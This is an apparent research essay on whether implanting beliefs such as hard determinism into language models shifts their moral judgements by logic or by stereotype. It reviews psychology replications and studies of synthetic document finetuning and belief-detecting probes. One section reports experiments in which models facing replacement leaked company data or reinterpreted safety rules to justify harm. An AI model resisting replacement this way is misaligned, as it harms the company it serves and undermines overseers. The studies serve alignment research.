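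*Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017) compared people in many countries and found that believers in free will were less tolerant of unethical behaviour and more in favour of severe punishment. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who rejects free will, pointed out in a 2017 post on his blog Why Evolution Is True that the first effect was small and only just statistically significant.

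One would expect the link with punishment if people drew the conclusion that hard determinism supports. But the link could also arise if people who want to punish wrongdoers come to believe in free will because it justifies punishing them. Everett, Clark and colleagues (2021) argue in *Political differences in free will belief are associated with differences in moralization* that this is part of the explanation. In a sample of 14,707 people, conservatives reported a stronger belief in free will than liberals, and their stronger belief that people should answer for bad behaviour statistically accounted for the difference. In five other studies with 308,499 people, conservatives were more inclined than liberals to moralise, even about things with no political content, such as how morally bad a face looked.

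Everett and colleagues also found that conservatives and liberals disagreed about how freely someone had acted when the action stayed the same and only the person who did it changed. That is hard to explain if people first decide whether humans have free will and then work out whom to blame. *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?* cites related research in which people attributed more free will to bad acts than to good ones, although a general belief in free will should apply equally to both. The Psychologist's *We tend to see acts we disapprove of as deliberate* (2020) notes that some of the results were mixed.

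If blame does come first, some people who write sympathetically about criminals and sceptically about free will had the sympathy before the scepticism. A language model could learn from their writing that the two opinions tend to occur together without learning any argument that leads from one to the other. It would then blame the bicycle thief less because of that association, even though hard determinism does give a reason to do so.

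Economic opinions fit the secular-liberal picture less well. The writer James Miles had argued that belief in free will encourages contempt for the poor. Vonasch and Baumeister tested this with an online survey in *Implications of free will beliefs for basic theory and societal benefit* (2013). Instead, people who believed more strongly in free will had more empathy with the working poor and a greater desire for economic equality. Belief in a just world went with many of the attitudes Miles had described. So a model that came to doubt free will and then raised its answer for the top tax rate from 40% to 60% might be moving away from the views of the doubters in that survey.

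None of these links is strong enough to identify someone as a determinist. *Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, a review of the research, describes the correlations between belief in free will and other variables as "modest or negligible".

### What philosophers who hold these views also think

Few members of the public have considered hard determinism or moral anti-realism under those names, but philosophers have. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism and 11.2% towards the view that there is no free will. Another 18.8% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. On morality, 62.1% favoured realism and 26.1% anti-realism.

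The table gives some of the strongest correlations that Bourget and Chalmers report. The last column is a judgement about the arguments and doesn't come from the survey.

| View | Other opinion | r | Does one give a reason for the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian free will | God exists | 0.45 | To some extent: many theists explain evil by saying that God gave people free will |
| Libertarian free will | Abortion is permissible | −0.44 | Not directly: religion probably affects both |
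| Libertarian free will | The mind is physical | −0.43 | Yes: a physical mind is harder to exempt from physical causes |
| Moral realism | Beauty is objective | 0.49 | To some extent: similar arguments apply to both kinds of value |
| Moral realism | The meaning of life is objective | 0.48 | To some extent, for the same reason |
| Moral realism | Abstract objects such as numbers exist | 0.37 | To some extent: both views can require facts that are not physical |

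A correlation of 0.45 is large for opinions. The counts behind it are on the survey's website, in PhilPeople's *Free will*. Among philosophers who took a side on both questions, 55% of libertarians believed in God, compared with 12% of those who rejected libertarianism.

Most philosophers who reject libertarianism are compatibilists, so this doesn't show that hard determinists tend to be atheists who think the mind is physical and abortion permissible. Denying free will altogether correlates much more weakly with other opinions. None of the correlations that PhilPeople lists for this view is above 0.25, so it accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in any of the other answers listed. The correlations are low partly because so few philosophers hold the view, and a rare opinion can't correlate very highly with a common one. Still, someone who guessed a philosopher's other opinions from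 their denial of free will would often be wrong.

Political correlations are weaker than religious ones. In the 2009 version of the survey, which had 931 respondents, libertarianism about free will had a correlation of 0.385 with belief in God, according to PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*. Its correlation was only −0.18 with egalitarian politics and 0.14 with political libertarianism, according to a summary by the economics site Econlib (2010). So philosophers who reject libertarian free will lean slightly to the left. Moral realism had a correlation of 0.23 with libertarian free will, so the two beliefs discussed here are slightly associated with each other.

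Moral anti-realism seems to be even less political. The 2020 survey's list of the strongest correlations with moral realism, which goes down to about 0.35, includes no political opinions. Bourget and Chalmers also looked for clusters of views across 100 questions. They found some small clusters but no large ones, and the single dimension that best summarised the answers captured only 12.3% of the variation. Philosophers may be unusual, though. They spend their careers separating views that other people hold together, so one would expect fewer clusters among them than among the general public.

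David Yaden and Derek Anderson gave philosophers the same kind of questionnaire, along with measures of personality, well-being and life experience. According to Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers’ Views?*, they had 314 respondents, and facts such as age, gender and income didn't predict philosophical views. But according to a summary of the paper by Yaden, hard determinists reported more depression and lower satisfaction with life, and people who had used psychedelic drugs were more likely to regard moral and aesthetic values as subjective.

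The result about depression might mean that losing belief in free will is depressing, or that depressed people find it easier to believe they aren't in control. The result about psychedelics is more clearly a correlation that the belief doesn't support, because moral anti-realism gives no reason to take drugs. If a model became more favourable towards psychedelics after researchers implanted anti-realism in it, that would be good evidence that it was following a stereotype.

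### How unrelated opinions come to go together

In 2004 an American television advertisement mocked supporters of the presidential candidate Howard Dean as people who drank lattes and drove Volvos. Viewers understood the stereotype, although no political principle implies a taste for lattes. *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) examines how such connections arise. It uses American survey data to show that political views are correlated with many tastes and habits, and that demographic differences can't explain most of these correlations.

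Their explanation needs only two ordinary tendencies. People spend more time with others who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, and they pick up opinions and habits from the people they spend time with. In DellaPosta and colleagues' computer simulation of these tendencies, tiny initial links between politics and lifestyle grew until the population contained recognisable "latte liberals" and "bird-hunting conservatives".

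Suppose that people who doubt free will are slightly less religious than average, and that less religious people are slightly more likely to live in cities. Some of them become friends. One buys a bicycle, and a few of the others copy him. Because they now share cycling, they see more of each other and less of people who drive, so the next thing to become popular, whether a podcast or a tax policy, spreads among the same people. After enough rounds of this, doubting free will could predict cycling, even though nobody in the group has ever argued from one to the other.

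Sometimes, though, there is a reason for the link between a political view and a habit. A later study found that liberals do drink more lattes. Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* reports that living near a café that served lattes, having more money and being a woman all predicted latte drinking, but none of them explained the political difference. Attitudes to globalisation explained it best, because conservatives tended to avoid products that sounded foreign. Someone who dislikes foreign things has some reason to avoid a drink with an Italian name.

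That makes it harder to tell whether a model is following a stereotype. An answer that looks unrelated to the implanted belief, such as one about income tax, could still follow from it through an attitude that nobody thought to measure. The latte researchers found the linking attitude only because they asked about it.

In a 2015 post on LSE USAPP, the London School of Economics blog on American politics, DellaPosta and colleagues worried that once arbitrary tastes come to signal political sides, the two sides lose the common ground that makes compromise possible. Such tastes also make it easier to guess a stranger's politics from a few sentences of their writing.

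### What believers are like and what people write about them

The survey findings above are correlates, meaning facts about the people who hold a belief. A stereotype is a common idea of what those people are like, and it may be wrong. Language models learn mainly from text, so what they learn about determinists is closer to the stereotype, except where the text is accurate.

Text can mislead readers about the people who hold a belief. Most people who doubt free will never publish a word about it, while a few write about it constantly. Coyne, for example, has blogged for years about free will and about religion, both of which he rejects. In his post on the study by Martin and colleagues, he says that we know determinism to be true and should work out its consequences for society. Someone who learned about determinists from blogs would often read Coyne but would never come across the respondents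 in Carey and Paulhus's studies whose determinism went with respect for authority. Opponents also write about determinists, and novelists invent characters who hold such beliefs. Fiction often includes a character who announces that nothing is right or wrong and then commits a murder, but such characters are not evidence of how the 26.1% of philosophers who favour anti-realism behave.

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers's report on the 2009 survey, found that philosophers had inaccurate beliefs about how common various views were in their own profession. Text written by outsiders is probably even less accurate, since they have less contact with philosophers.

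Researchers could compare a model with an implanted belief against two different profiles. In the first, a philosopher who denies free will differs slightly from other philosophers on a few questions. In the second, which is easy to assemble from popular writing, a determinist is a secular progressive with a scientific education and strong opinions about church. A model that moved far towards the second profile would differ from other people more than real determinists do. It would still be tracking a stereotype, but a researcher who compared it only with survey data might not recognise this.

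### Experiments that weaken belief in free will

Correlations can't show whether a belief changes anything, so psychologists have tried changing the belief. The best-known experiments are in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). In the first, 30 students read either a neutral passage or one that presented human behaviour as the product of genes and environment. They then did mental arithmetic on a computer that, because of a supposed fault, displayed the answer to each problem unless they pressed a key in time. Those who had read the deterministic passage let the answers appear more often. In the second experiment, people who had read deterministic statements paid themselves for more correct answers than they had probably given.

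Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, found that the second effect was very large (d = 1.32). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

Hard determinism does not imply cheating, on either Pereboom's view or Haji's. If the deterministic passage did cause cheating, it may have given people an excuse or made them feel that resisting temptation was pointless. That would be a side effect of the belief on human motivation, not a conclusion drawn from the belief or a trait of typical believers. There is no obvious reason for this effect to carry over to a language model, unless the model's training data described it.

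Shariff and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, studied an outcome that does follow logically from the belief. Some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that a person's mind is just the behaviour of nerve cells, while others read a neutral passage. Everyone then read about a man who had beaten someone to death and would receive treatment that was almost certain to stop him from offending again. When asked how long he should spend in prison after the treatment, readers of Crick's passage chose about five years on average, and readers of the neutral passage about ten. In another experiment, articles about how the brain works mechanically also led to milder sentences (d = 0.45, according to Monroe and colleagues).

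Because the treatment removes the need to protect the public from this man, the main reasons left to punish him are retribution and deterring others. Hard determinism removes the case for retribution but not for deterrence, so it implies roughly what the study found, a shorter sentence but not zero. This study is the first place to look for evidence that people's moral judgements follow what a belief implies.

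### What happened when other researchers tried again

Monroe and colleagues tested the main idea again with much larger groups. In their first study, 1,080 people recruited online rewrote 15 statements in their own words. One group received deterministic statements, and the other received neutral facts, such as how much of the Earth the oceans cover. Some participants could then take up to a dollar from a partner. Others learned that one worker had taken 80 cents from another, and either rated how much they blamed the worker who took it or decided how much of his money to take away.

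The statements weakened belief in free will. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with "I have free will" averaged 66.8 in the deterministic group and 82.6 in the control group. But the effects on the three outcomes were small (d = 0.08 for stealing, 0.06 for blame and 0.13 for punishment), and all were compatible with no effect. The upper end of the margin of error for punishment was 0.34, so an effect as large as Shariff's 0.45 seems unlikely here. However, taking 80 cents is a much less serious offence than killing someone, so people may have had little desire for retribution that the statements could reduce.

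Monroe and colleagues wondered whether they had used the wrong argument, so they tried six others on 275 people at a beach in Rhode Island, including ones based on genes, brain scans, destiny and a supercomputer that predicts what people will do. None of the arguments affected how much people blamed a wrongdoer or how wrong they thought his action was. Across the arguments, 92% of people said it was certainly correct that he had the capacity for choice.

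Another of their experiments suggests why. In a video, a woman ended up with ten dollars that belonged to her partner. In one version she chose to take it, and in the other a roll of a die decided. Some participants read the deterministic statements before judging her. Whether she had chosen to take the money accounted for 27% of the variation in blame, while reading the statements accounted for about 1%, which wasn't distinguishable from chance.

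A large project published in 2015, which tried to replicate 100 psychology findings, also failed to reproduce the cheating result. Buttrick and colleagues (2020) tried again with 621 participants, partly with a clearer passage and a better questionnaire, in case the earlier replication had failed because its materials were hard to follow. The difference in cheating was d = 0.08, again compatible with zero. This time the passages didn't detectably change people's belief in free will either, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether changing that belief affects cheating.

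People who already doubt free will don't seem to behave worse either. Crone and Levy, whose research Coyne discusses in *New study* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018), found no correlation between belief in free will and moral behaviour, though they could have detected one as small as 0.1. They concluded that earlier researchers may have greatly overstated the connection.

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will reduced belief in it by about 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by about 0.17. After correcting for small samples and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, Genschow and colleagues found little evidence that these arguments changed anything else, including how people punish or whether they cheat.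 In a separate study, they gave 87 professional judges a text against free will. The judges' belief in free will fell, but they recommended the same sentences.

In a 2022 post on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne overstated the meta-analysis's result with a headline saying that people who stop believing in free will suffer no long-term consequences. Almost all of the experiments measured people within minutes of reading a short text, so they can't show what happens to someone who stops believing in free will for ten years. It is also doubtful that any of the participants stopped believing in it. In the first study by Monroe and colleagues, people in the deterministic group still leaned, on average, towards agreeing that they had free will.

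### What the null results mean

Monroe and colleagues suggest that participants who went on blaming the worker who took 80 cents were consistent by their own standards, rather than ignoring the moral implications of their metaphysical beliefs. In the researchers' earlier work, most people described free will as the ability to make a choice without much outside pressure. A person can have that ability without being an exception to the laws of nature, so the statement that brain activity determines all behaviour doesn't show that the worker had no choice.

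If so, they lacked the bridge premise, and entailment-tracking predicts the null results. Those results would count against entailment-tracking only if the participants had accepted that premise, which hardly any of these experiments checked. An implant of hard determinism would include the premise and present it in tens of thousands of documents, whereas Monroe's study used 15 sentences.

However, newspapers, textbooks and popular books repeated for years that people who stop believing in free will start to cheat, and far fewer readers will have heard about the failed replications. A model trained on that material may well have learned to associate determinists with dishonesty. If implanting hard determinism made a model more willing to cheat, the model might be copying a finding about determinists that other researchers couldn't reproduce.

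### An experiment on moral realism and giving

There is much less evidence on moral anti-realism. The best-known experiment is in *Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2013). A street fundraiser asked passers-by to give to a charity for poor children. She first asked some of them a question favouring moral realism, about whether some things are simply right or wrong wherever you come from. She asked others a question favouring anti-realism, about whether culture and upbringing shape our values so that moral questions have no absolute answers. People who heard the realist question were about twice as likely to donate as people who heard the anti-realist question or no question. In a second experiment, online participants who had considered the realist question said they would give more than those who had considered the anti-realist one.

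On the street, people who heard the anti-realist question gave about as often as people who heard no question, so the difference came from the realist question. The result therefore doesn't show that moral anti-realism makes people selfish. The realist question was also a prompt to agree that some things are right and others wrong, just before someone asked people to help a child. Being reminded of their own moral beliefs could have made them give more often without changing their view of what morality is.

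Moral realism doesn't imply giving more either. A realist would also have to believe that helping poor children is objectively good, and an anti-realist can care about those children just as much. So if a model became less generous after researchers implanted anti-realism, it would not be drawing a conclusion from the belief, and there is little evidence that real anti-realists are less generous. The donation result comes from an experiment that used a brief prompt, much like the free-will experiments that later failed to replicate, and it needs to be repeated with a large sample before anyone relies on it.

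## The case that moral change follows the belief's content

Reading short passages against free will barely changed how people judged wrongdoers. But training a language model on tens of thousands of documents that assert a claim can change what it does on tasks quite unlike the documents. One explanation is that the model uses the claim as a premise, together with its other beliefs. If so, its moral judgements should change only where the claim bears on them.

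Training could plausibly teach a language model to work out what a belief implies. Much of the training text contains reasoning, such as proofs, court judgments and arguments in comment threads, and the next line is easier to predict if the model can work out what follows from the lines before it. A model that has learned this skill could also apply it to new claims. For example, it could derive a judgement about bicycle thieves from hard determinism itself, even if it had never read a determinist's opinion of them.

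On this view, implanting hard determinism in a model should change its judgements of what both the thief and the banker deserve, but not how warmly it describes churchgoing. Implanting determinism alone should lower blame only in models that already hold the bridge premise that determinism rules out desert. Two models could therefore disagree about the thief even though both had reasoned correctly from the same documents.

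The researchers whose results support the view defend it only for the facts, values, religious teachings and beliefs about the self that they implanted, not for metaphysical beliefs. Slocum and colleagues say their work leaves out normative beliefs.

### Testing whether a model uses what it was taught

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and tested how deeply the model believed each one. They began with tasks in which the claim matters but isn't the subject. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Inferring a maintenance budget from an oven temperature takes several steps, as does inferring from determinism how to judge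 a thief.

They then challenged the belief in three ways. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.

Finally, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes as it reads them. They trained a probe on general knowledge and checked whether it classed the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find any difference between the false claims and real knowledge.

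| Test | Persuasive prompt | Direct editing of weights | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the claim in related tasks? | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Does it keep the claim when challenged? | Often not | Usually not | Usually |
| Does an ordinary probe class the claim as true? | Usually | Less often | Usually |
| Does the claim pass the stricter probe? | No | No | Only if it is very plausible |

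The results for SDF depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. All the claims about events after the model's training cutoff passed the stricter probe, as did three of the five about earlier events. Technical falsehoods, such as the one about Roman concrete, affected the model's behaviour but didn't pass. Claims that contradict basic science did worst. The model trained on cubic gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, but it could still identify the cubic law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

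On most of the tests, the probability that the untrained model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in success. Researchers could measure this probability for hard determinism before writing any documents.

A model might reason its way out of an implanted belief, especially one with well-known objections. To test this, Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. This made almost no difference to how often it endorsed six implanted claims. When the model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that answer later. This is encouraging for attempts to implant determinism, but determinism may be a harder case, because training data contains centuries of arguments about it, unlike implanted claims such as the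 right temperature for a cake.

In the experiment most useful for this question, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as models trained on more varied documents when asked directly about the claim, but much worse on tasks that used it indirectly. The researchers conclude that varied documents force a model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge.

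Another possibility is that varied documents mention more of the consequences. A corpus with an oven manual, a safety leaflet and a bakery's accounts may contain something close to the answer to a later test question. The results can't fully separate these explanations, so a model that passes such a test may have remembered the conclusion rather than inferred it.

### Reasoning from a claim in the prompt

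Sutradhar and Roger avoid this problem, although they had a different purpose. They tested their model on claims for which it had seen no documents. One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that accepts this has to work out the answer when asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is, because it has read no document that gives the answer.

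On estimates like this and on questions about consequences, the model reasoned from most kinds of claim nearly as often as a model trained with SDF on that one claim. It did less well on practical tasks such as debugging code, where it more often cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, after training on 100 claims, the model acted on new ones without citing the prompt 65% of the time, compared with 86% after training on ten thousand. It seems to have learned to treat any claim it was given as background knowledge.

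Claims about events after the training data ended were an exception. SDF implants these claims most deeply, and the prompt-trained model fell short of SDF on them in every test. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had no information about these events and therefore attributed the claims to the prompt. Training data includes a great deal about free will, so a model might more easily present hard determinism as its own opinion, but nobody has tried this.

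They also checked whether the model represented the claims as false internally. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make more likely. In the original model, the lens often showed words such as "false" and "mistaken" when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, it showed them about as rarely as in an SDF model answering from its own implanted belief.

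The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores, but they point out that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt, so the results from before this training are better evidence.

It is more surprising that the model presents a belief's consequences as its own knowledge than that it can work them out. Even the untrained model could reason from a false claim in its prompt, so there is little doubt that the model can reason from a premise. It is harder to tell whether it does so when the premise is in its weights, the conclusion is moral and nobody has asked it to reason.

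### The same cheese for different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to morality, because they implanted reasons for certain preferences. A Model Spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Developers usually teach it by training the model on example conversations, but the same examples can fit several principles. Li and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and the conversations, in which they trained the model on synthetic documents discussing the spec and the reasons behind it.

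To demonstrate this, they wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One reason was valuing affordability and accessibility, and the other was a fondness for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

The copies ended up with different values. The model that had read about affordability chose cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion. The model that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. They also tested models that had read the documents and received ordinary chat training, but without the cheese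 conversations. These models showed the values less strongly, so the cheese conversations also contributed to the effect.

This is the clearest case of a stated reason determining how a model generalises, and a similar experiment could test moral judgements. One model could be trained on documents that explain leniency towards bicycle thieves by hard determinism, and another on documents that explain it by sympathy for the poor. Both would then receive the same training on lenient verdicts, and researchers would ask them about the banker who hid money from the tax office. The model that had learned the determinist reason should deny that he deserves to suffer, while the model that had learned sympathy for the poor could judge him as harshly as before.

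But the documents in the cheese study named the wider value. They attributed the model's preferences to caring about affordability, and the model later preferred an affordable coat. It had to recognise which coat was affordable, but it didn't have to work out that affordability was the value. Hard determinism would require a further inference, because a document stating only that nobody has free will doesn't mention leniency, and the model would have to connect the two itself.

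The inference in the determinism case may also run in the opposite direction from the one in the cheese study. In the cheese study, the model learned a conclusion (these cheeses are better) and a reason that would explain it, and learning the conclusion seems to have made the model accept the reason more strongly. A model given a belief in determinism would start with the reason and have to infer the conclusion.

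The pro-America result is also weak because liking American cheese for being American doesn't commit anyone to a position on economic policy, yet people who deliberately buy American may well have typical opinions about it. A model that moved towards those opinions could be applying the value it was taught or imitating the sort of person who talks about it. Preferring a cheap coat is much closer to simply applying the value taught.

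### Reasons for accepting being replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method in a more serious scenario, where models were in charge of a company's email and discovered that they might be replaced. The models could try to prevent this through harmful acts such as leaking company data. The spec for this experiment argued that fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and that a model with so little information about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about the parts of the model's existence that won't last.

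Training on the documents and then on example conversations cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations that included written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents alone did not come close to the combined result either. Models trained on the documents first also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a similar result. With enough conversations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

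A doctrine about impermanence is metaphysical, so this is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a metaphysical premise affecting conduct, but it isn't very close. The spec explained what attitude to take towards replacement and gave several arguments for it, so nobody knows how much the Buddhist one contributed. The experiment shows that models can act on reasons they have read, provided the documents state the practical conclusion and later examples demonstrate it.

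To test whether the explanations themselves mattered, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second explained the values behind each rule. The third split each rule into many smaller ones and matched the second in length, so that extra text alone couldn't account for a difference between those two.

Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The explanations were better at reducing how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model that has learned why a rule exists seems less likely to reinterpret it in this way, as one would expect if the model uses the reason as a premise. However, spelling out more rules also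 helped, and that requires less inference from the model.

The timing of the documents may also matter. In the comments on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the cheese models read the documents before any chat training, when they hadn't yet learned to be an assistant called Llama. The email tests used finished chat models, because the team wanted to know whether the method would help models already in use. Another commenter worried that a model that already knows what it is might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and act to match it. A chat model trained on determinist documents could likewise give the determinist answer about the thief because that answer seems to be expected.

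Values learned from documents can also wear off. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from such documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training and didn't appear in more realistic evaluations. The effect Li and colleagues found may have lasted because the later conversations supported what the documents said. Implanting determinism in a finished model and testing it immediately would avoid this problem, but wouldn't show whether the belief would survive ordinary development.

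### Beliefs about the self

The cheese models were trained on documents that stated their values. Wu and colleagues instead trained models on first-person reactions that left the belief unstated. Words that named a belief, such as "incapable" or "worthless", appeared in at most about 1% of these replies, but the models' answers on other subjects still shifted towards that belief.

Training affected which belief the models expressed as well as how gloomy or cheerful their answers were. If it had changed only the tone, training on "incapable" should have raised "worthless" and "unlovable" answers by as much as "incapable" ones. Among answers with the right tone, however, the models picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split. In a statistical comparison, the specific belief had about twice the effect of tone (coefficients of 0.36 and 0.18), and its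 effect was positive in all ten models. Training on "unlovable" was an exception, because it raised "worthless" answers more than "unlovable" ones. Clinicians who sorted the answers also confused these two beliefs most often.

Other simple explanations didn't fit the results any better. Training on neutral replies didn't produce the shift, and no answer in the questionnaire appeared word for word in the training data. When the researchers trained only on the sentences where the belief was hardest to guess, the effect was smaller overall but spread to other subjects in the same proportion.

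The belief also changed the models' behaviour. Models trained to feel incapable said "I don't know" more often than models trained to feel capable, although both could answer equally many questions. On questions that both could answer, the incapable models said it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Wu and colleagues had predicted this, and it makes sense as an inference, since someone who is bad at things has reason to distrust their own answers.

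Two of their other findings are harder to explain as inference. Judgements about other people changed by about as much as judgements about the self, even for a man called Jordan who never appeared in the training. Believing "I am incapable" gives no reason to think Jordan is incapable. The models also didn't express a belief more strongly in the situations it concerned. When the researchers subtracted the score each answer received after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief. The model had largely come to prefer a certain kind of answer, whatever the question.

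The theory behind the predictions also can't show whether a model is following a belief's logic or imitating people who hold it. The theory comes from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose work underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, and it describes how people with such beliefs typically think and act. A model given the belief "I am incapable" would say "I don't know" more often in either case.

### From a moral outlook to a refusal

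In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) tested whether a model that learns to say something is wrong will also refuse to help with it, even though nobody has trained it to refuse on moral grounds.

In one experiment, a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters was trained to answer as a Catholic. Of the 6,000 training examples, 45% were Catholic answers to questions about baptism, abortion or why God made the world. Another 45% were ordinary factual answers, and 10% were refusals with no moral content, such as declining to interpret gibberish. The model refused about 80% of some 40 requests that a strict Catholic might object to, such as one for arguments that contraception had improved the world. It refused only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism. When the non-moral refusals were left out of training, the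 model refused only 17% of the objectionable requests and deflected or half-answered another 17%. It usually gave the information requested, often without mentioning any Catholic belief. Sometimes it objected first, as when it said that abortion was wrong and then listed the arguments for it.

That last result suggests a possible problem for experiments on determinism. A model may hold a view and fail to act on it because its training hasn't shown it the kind of response the view implies. For example, a model that has only ever given confident verdicts on thieves may need to see that it can decline to blame someone.

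The Catholic model could have learned to refuse from the many examples online of Catholics refusing to do things, so its refusals don't show that the model was following Catholic doctrine. To rule this out, 1a3orn invented a religion, Gramenism, in which God is the Eternal Blade, present in all grasses, and growing or eating only one kind of grain is a sin. Because the religion was new, the model couldn't have picked up its followers' habits in pretraining. After training on 12,000 examples in the same proportions, the model refused about 60% of requests that conflicted with the religion, including one for help planting a lawn with a single kind of grass.

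If a model can act on a doctrine that has never had any followers, the doctrine's content must explain some of its behaviour. This makes Gramenism a better test than Catholicism, but it doesn't rule out the influence of stereotypes. Several of the published refusals are responses to requests to call Gramenism dumb, and almost any devout believer would object to that about their own religion. A commenter on the post suggests that the Catholic model combined three familiar characters: an assistant, a Catholic and someone who says no when appropriate. The Gramenist model could likewise have imitated religious people in general.

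One of the model's mistakes supports this reading. Gramenism forbids single-grain bread, but when asked for a recipe, the model gave one and praised the bread for honouring "the divine unity of one grain". It kept the pious tone but reversed the doctrine. 1a3orn suspects a larger model might have learned the doctrine better, but the example shows that a model can sound like a believer without following the belief's content.

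The model also extended the doctrine to a new subject. When someone asked for reasons why liberal economics is false, it answered that such economics reduces diverse systems to a single form, just as a field of one crop does. The argument is eccentric, but it does apply the religion's central principle. A determinist model would be doing something similar if it reached its judgement of the banker by reasoning from the case of the thief.

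1a3orn calls the results preliminary, and they rest on small sets of questions, with answers graded by another language model. The inference they require is also short. The model is trained explicitly on the claim that abortion is gravely wrong, so it needs only the further idea that one shouldn't help with what is gravely wrong. Hard determinism includes no judgement about stealing, so a model given that belief has no such starting point.

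### Similar values don't spread to each other

If training changed a model through a belief's content, one might expect training on one value to have the most effect on support for values with similar descriptions. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Claude's constitution, trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time, and measured how each model's support for the others changed. They used more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values favour different actions.

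Similarity between the written descriptions barely predicted the measured changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order. Comparing the models' internal activations in answers that supported or opposed each value gave the best predictions, with a correlation of 0.45. Comparing only the text of such answers also worked much better than comparing descriptions.

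This counts against the view that content drives the change, but doesn't refute it. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether one claim supports another. "Nobody has free will" and "everybody has free will" differ by one word but contradict each other, and "nobody has free will" may support "the thief doesn't deserve to suffer" even though they share no words. Liu and colleagues also trained models on answers that displayed a value rather than documents that argued for a claim. A fairer test would be to ask philosophers which judgements a belief supports, then check whether their list predicts the changes better than the typical opinions of people who hold the belief.

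## The case that moral change follows the type of person who holds the belief

Documents that assert hard determinism might instead change a model's moral judgements by changing what kind of speaker it sounds like. Training a model to predict text rewards good guesses about the author, because they make the rest of an article easier to predict. The model would then blame the bicycle thief less because people who deny free will tend to blame thieves less in their writing.

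### How a model could infer its speaker

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that someone may write formally at work and casually to friends but keep the same values, so working out those values helps to predict both kinds of writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining. They argue that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to.

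On this view, any further training text is evidence about who the Assistant is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the model as shifting towards the persona that best explains the new text. In terms of probability:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability that speaker A would write this ÷ probability that speaker B would write this)

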